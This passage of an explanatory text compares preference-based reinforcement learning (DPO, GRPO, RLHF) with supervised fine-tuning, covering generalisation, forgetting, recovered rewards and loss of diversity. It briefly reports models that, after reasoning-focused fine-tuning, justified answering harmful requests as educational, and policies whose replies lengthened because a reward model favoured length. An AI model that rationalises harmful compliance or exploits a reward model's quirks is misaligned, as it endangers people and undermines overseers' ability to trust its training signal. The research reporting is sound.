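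Direct fitting puts the left side into the Bradley–Terry model, and reward modelling puts in the right side. A reward model and its best policy therefore give every recorded choice the same probability. If every reward function the network can represent has a matching policy, and every policy has a matching reward function, then the best-fitting reward model leads to the best-fitting policy. A second theorem shows that, with the KL penalty restored, reward modelling leads to the policy DPO would find, provided the network can represent it. Both theorems assume perfect optimisation but hold for any amount of data.

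A third theorem concerns a method that trains a model to prefer a demonstration to an answer it has just written. In a simple version, the expected update is exactly that of SFT, because the pushes on the policy's own answers cancel out:

Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Fresh answers therefore make no difference on average unless something distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

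### Summaries with one optimiser throughout

In practice, online training does better than offline training. Earlier studies often compared offline DPO with PPO, which differ in algorithm as well as data. Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both offline and online training, on the Reddit summaries and human comparisons published by Stiennon and colleagues. They trained the policy and the reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised model. The reward model differed only by an extra layer that outputs a score.

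For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became a new preference pair. GPT-4o judged the final summaries. Online DPO beat offline DPO when both used the same settings and number of updates. Its advantage in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of human data.

Online training could also improve a policy already trained with offline DPO, and it helped more than a second pass through the original comparisons. The reward model was trained on those same comparisons, so it had evidently learned something from them that the policy had not.

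### Rival explanations

Offline training may fail to keep the policy near its starting point. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers, but the DPO loss depends only on answers in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO therefore need data that covers the possible answers more fully than online RLHF requires. The DPO loss can fall while the policy drifts toward answers that no judge has seen. Online training would soon sample such answers, and the reward model and KL penalty could then make them less likely again.

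Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage matters but doubt that it explains the whole gap. When other researchers added a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, the gap only partly closed. Some methods that ignore the starting model also work well, and Swamy and colleagues' online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation.

Fresh answers might make the optimisation easier, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier to solve even if the original clues already determine the solution. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the data for online training by adding prompts, with labels from the reward model, but the win rate barely changed.

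Reward models may make better use of varied data than policies do. The researchers tested this with a narrow dataset of only the supervised model's own summaries, which GPT-4o had compared. Online training still improved the policy produced by offline DPO, but when it started from the supervised model, it only matched offline DPO. The offline data was on-policy at the start, so the result fits the view that fresh answers matter once the policy has changed.

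Another possibility is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with two scores computed from a policy's token probabilities, one of them the score that DPO uses. The ordinary reward model picked the best summaries in best-of-n sampling. But it was also the most accurate of the three on held-out comparisons like those in its training data, so better handling of unfamiliar answers can't be the root cause.

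### Why judging may be easier to learn

Swamy and colleagues favour the generation–verification gap as the explanation, and they apply it to what a network has to learn. A reward model can score a finished Suez answer by checking the year, whereas a policy must choose every token in light of all the ways the answer could continue. DPO's score is a sum over tokens, so fitting it means learning a value for each token, which can take more data than learning to judge whole answers.

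If networks tend to find simple functions first, the reward model will be fairly simple. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are best for some simple reward, while offline training searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, RLHF gives the same result as offline training restricted to this smaller set. The reward model thus narrows the search without adding information. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

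If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. To test this, the researchers asked for two-word summaries, which need hardly any planning, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. They also replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a version of the word-overlap measure described earlier. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training gave no improvement here, although another pass of offline DPO gave a slight one, so the policy still had room to improve.

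Both results fit the theory, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and the coverage theory therefore also predicts a smaller gap. ROUGE-L is hard for a reward model to learn, and almost any theory predicts that a poor reward model would help little.

The study also leaves open why networks find simple functions first. The gap should disappear with enough human data, but it stayed roughly constant at every size the researchers tried. They infer that learning to write good summaries directly would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains. They did not test tasks that require long planning, where they expect a larger advantage. Since every run used DPO, the results support using on-policy answers and a separate reward model but don't show any benefit from policy gradients.

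### How fresh the answers need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average. They also varied how often they updated the model generating the answers to match the model being trained. All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model trained on preferences scored the replies to chat prompts.

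| Method | Updates between refreshes | Mathematics (MATH500) | Chat (AlpacaEval win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On mathematics, the differences among the online and semi-online methods were about the size of the statistical error. On chat, GRPO scored below online DPO but well above offline DPO. The policy gradient therefore gave no advantage over DPO with fresh answers, and the answers didn't need to be perfectly fresh. Semi-online training also lets developers generate many answers in parallel between refreshes, but on chat, refreshing only every 100 updates made training too unstable.

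All the methods used the same source of reward within each task, so extra human data can't explain the gap. But the chat runs went through the same 1,000 prompts many times, and online training produced new answers on each pass while offline training reused its original ones, so the online runs also learned from more varied answers. The reward model gave longer replies higher scores, and the policies' replies grew longer, though the benchmark adjusts for this.

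### Applying skills under new rules

Another argument for reinforcement learning is that it teaches skills that carry over to new situations. The best-known evidence is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). In one task, a model must combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, the model navigates city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". Other tests changed the images, from black suits to red or from New York to other cities.

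The researchers gave a Llama model with 11 billion parameters some initial SFT. They then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation:

| Change in the test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Direction words (accuracy per step) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
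| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

SFT made the models worse on every changed version of the task. The fall to 1.3% probably means the model kept giving compass directions despite the new instructions. When the card values changed, the benefit of reinforcement learning was small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. Accuracy under the new values rose by about 0.5 points with one attempt and by 6 points with ten.

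Reinforcement learning also couldn't replace SFT here. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every run on the card game failed, because the model's output was so rambling that the checker couldn't extract an answer to reward. Reinforcement learning couldn't fix a model that had been through too much SFT, either.

### Rebuttals from better supervised training

Later work suggests that some of these failures came from how researchers had used SFT. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, then tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was much better at mathematics, but had gained little on some other tests and was worse at following instructions. Its scores outside mathematics recovered with further training.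 After eight passes, they had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions.

The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. The same model trained on a public dataset of poorer solutions fell to 20.4% on coding and 52.8% on following instructions. Smaller models benefited less from good solutions and tended to copy their length without copying useful behaviors, such as checking a step and going back. After training on good solutions, models also more often justified answering harmful requests, for instance by reasoning that the purpose was educational.

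Ren and colleagues show that SFT can carry over to new subjects, but they don't show that it does so as well as reinforcement learning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse. But reinforcement learning had sampled eight solutions per problem, so the team gave SFT more data.

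Giving SFT as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 39,000, closed most of the gap between them. The team then added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match the total number sampled. SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning, and better when the solutions came from a mixture of two models. The model improved even though SFT made the wrong solutions more likely, whereas reinforcement learning would have made them less likely. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions contain many correct steps. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rarer problem-solving methods, which proved useful on other tasks.

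This doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because 90% of the best mixture came from a model already trained with it. Solutions from a larger Qwen model worked less well on their own. Some of the measured differences may also reflect answer format more than reasoning. The model trained only on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, far below chance, so it probably failed to state its choices in the expected form.

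Other researchers dispute how much of the gap is inherent. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images, accepts that reinforcement learning has an advantage and proposes filtering the demonstrations to close the gap.

The best supervised model may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles with different versions of SFT, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. Some models that were ahead after SFT were behind after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to demonstrations that continue in ways the model itself would rarely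 follow, because reinforcement learning then seldom revisits those paths. When they gave less weight to tokens that led into such continuations, one 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy after reinforcement learning rose from 13.1% to 38.3%.

### Forgetting

Training on a new task can damage a model's existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They ran SFT and GRPO with dozens of settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly intact, while SFT reduced them substantially. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

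Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the starting model. Suppose a model answers the Suez question with "1869" 30% of the time, with "The canal opened in 1869" 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 60%. If correct answers are rewarded equally, ideal training keeps the ratio between the two wordings and ends at 75% and 25%. This policy's divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. If every demonstration uses the full sentence, SFT moves all the probability to that wording, and the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. Both policies always answer correctly, but SFT also changes the model's style for no benefit.

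Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for a right-or-wrong reward and under simplifying conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the always-right policy closest to the starting model. They also found that KL divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted forgetting well, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. They averaged this divergence over the starting model's answers, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's. The size of the change in the network's parameters was a much poorer predictor.

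To find out whether on-policy answers or negative examples reduced forgetting, they compared four methods on the science questions. GRPO used both. A simpler method trained only on the model's own correct answers. SFT used outside demonstrations, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, used outside examples of both good and bad answers. The two on-policy methods caused little forgetting and the other two caused more, so negative examples made no obvious difference. The cancellation described above helps explain this. With on-policy answers, subtracting the average reward turns some answers into negative examples but doesn't change the expected update.

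The policy gradient wasn't essential for preserving old abilities either. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning preserved them just as well as reinforcement learning did. In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate which correct labels lay closest to the starting model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting.

Ren and colleagues criticise comparisons of this kind for often starting from models that have already had instruction training, which makes the cause of any loss harder to identify. Shenfeld and colleagues used such a model in their language experiments, along with rewards that a program could check. Chu and colleagues and Hou and colleagues also used rewards of this kind, so none of these three studies tests learned preferences.

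With learned preferences, on-policy training can cause a lot of forgetting. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model online using only the chat reward model, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both the chat reward and a right-or-wrong reward raised it to 57.3%. Ouyang and colleagues had to add pretraining text to limit the performance lost during RLHF. A preference score usually has no maximum, so training can keep moving the policy away from the starting model, whereas with a right-or-wrong reward it can stop at the nearest policy that earns the maximum.

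### Rewards recovered from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning doesn't even require preference labels, because demonstrations can supply a reward. Working out a reward that would explain someone's behaviour is known as inverse reinforcement learning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT is a special case of one such method, so a model trained with SFT already contains a reward for each token. They estimate it by comparing the finished model with a copy saved halfway through SFT:

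r(token) = log π_SFT(token) − log π_half(token)

Suppose that, after "The canal opened in", the halfway model gives "1869" a probability of 0.5 and the finished model gives it 0.8. The reward for "1869" is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the probability of "1859" falls from 0.3 to 0.1, its reward is −1.1. If the reward were the finished model's log-probability alone, which is never positive, every extra token would be penalised and the policy would learn to write very short answers.

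This reward can locate a mistake within an answer. When Li and colleagues changed one step of a correct wage calculation to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, the wrong digit received a low reward, while most other tokens kept theirs. They then trained four models on 100,000 demonstrations and trained them further on the same prompts, using a simple policy-gradient method and the recovered reward. The resulting models consistently beat SFT alone on instruction-following tests.

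The puzzle about information applies here too, since the reward comes entirely from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning pushes the model further in the direction SFT was already taking it. If the demonstrations were teaching the model to guess, this reward would probably encourage more guessing.

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) uses a more direct reward. The model writes several answers, and a separate language model is used to score how close each one is in meaning to the demonstration. On AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on one dataset won 26.3% of comparisons, compared with 21.0% after SFT alone and 30.7% after SFT followed by this training. A good answer no longer loses out for using different words, but a sentence with the wrong year may still score highly because its overall meaning is so similar.

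These experiments also give some evidence on forgetting when training uses no automatic checks of correctness. With another dataset and a Llama model, SFT lowered the score on MMLU-Pro from 33.0% to 23.1%, while training on similarity left it at 32.7%. However, SFT did better on a coding test. The methods used different learning rates, which may account for part of the difference.

### Loss of variety

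*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared RLHF with SFT. RLHF generalised better to new inputs, especially those least like the training data, but produced much less varied answers.

The objective causes some loss of variety because it favours high-scoring answers over merely good ones. In the earlier invented example, training raised the probability of the long Suez answer from 0.3 to 0.9, and the policy's entropy fell from 1.03 nats to 0.33. This does no harm on a factual question if the favoured answer is right, but someone who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. A narrower policy also tries fewer approaches to a hard problem, which may be why, with 64 attempts at each problem, Verma's models solved fewer of them at least once.

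Lanchantin and colleagues saw the entropy of the next token fall sharply when they trained on mathematics with either online DPO or GRPO, even though a right-or-wrong reward shouldn't in theory favour one correct answer over another. Entropy fell less with the chat reward model. One possible reason for the sharp fall is that when one correct solution comes up more often by chance, training reinforces it more, which makes it come up more often still. Adding an entropy bonus did not reliably solve the problem.

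Offline DPO showed no such fall, but the researchers could have missed one because they measured entropy on the training answers, which the offline policy had not written. Variety can also shrink without reinforcement learning, as the earlier case of text-davinci-002 suggests.
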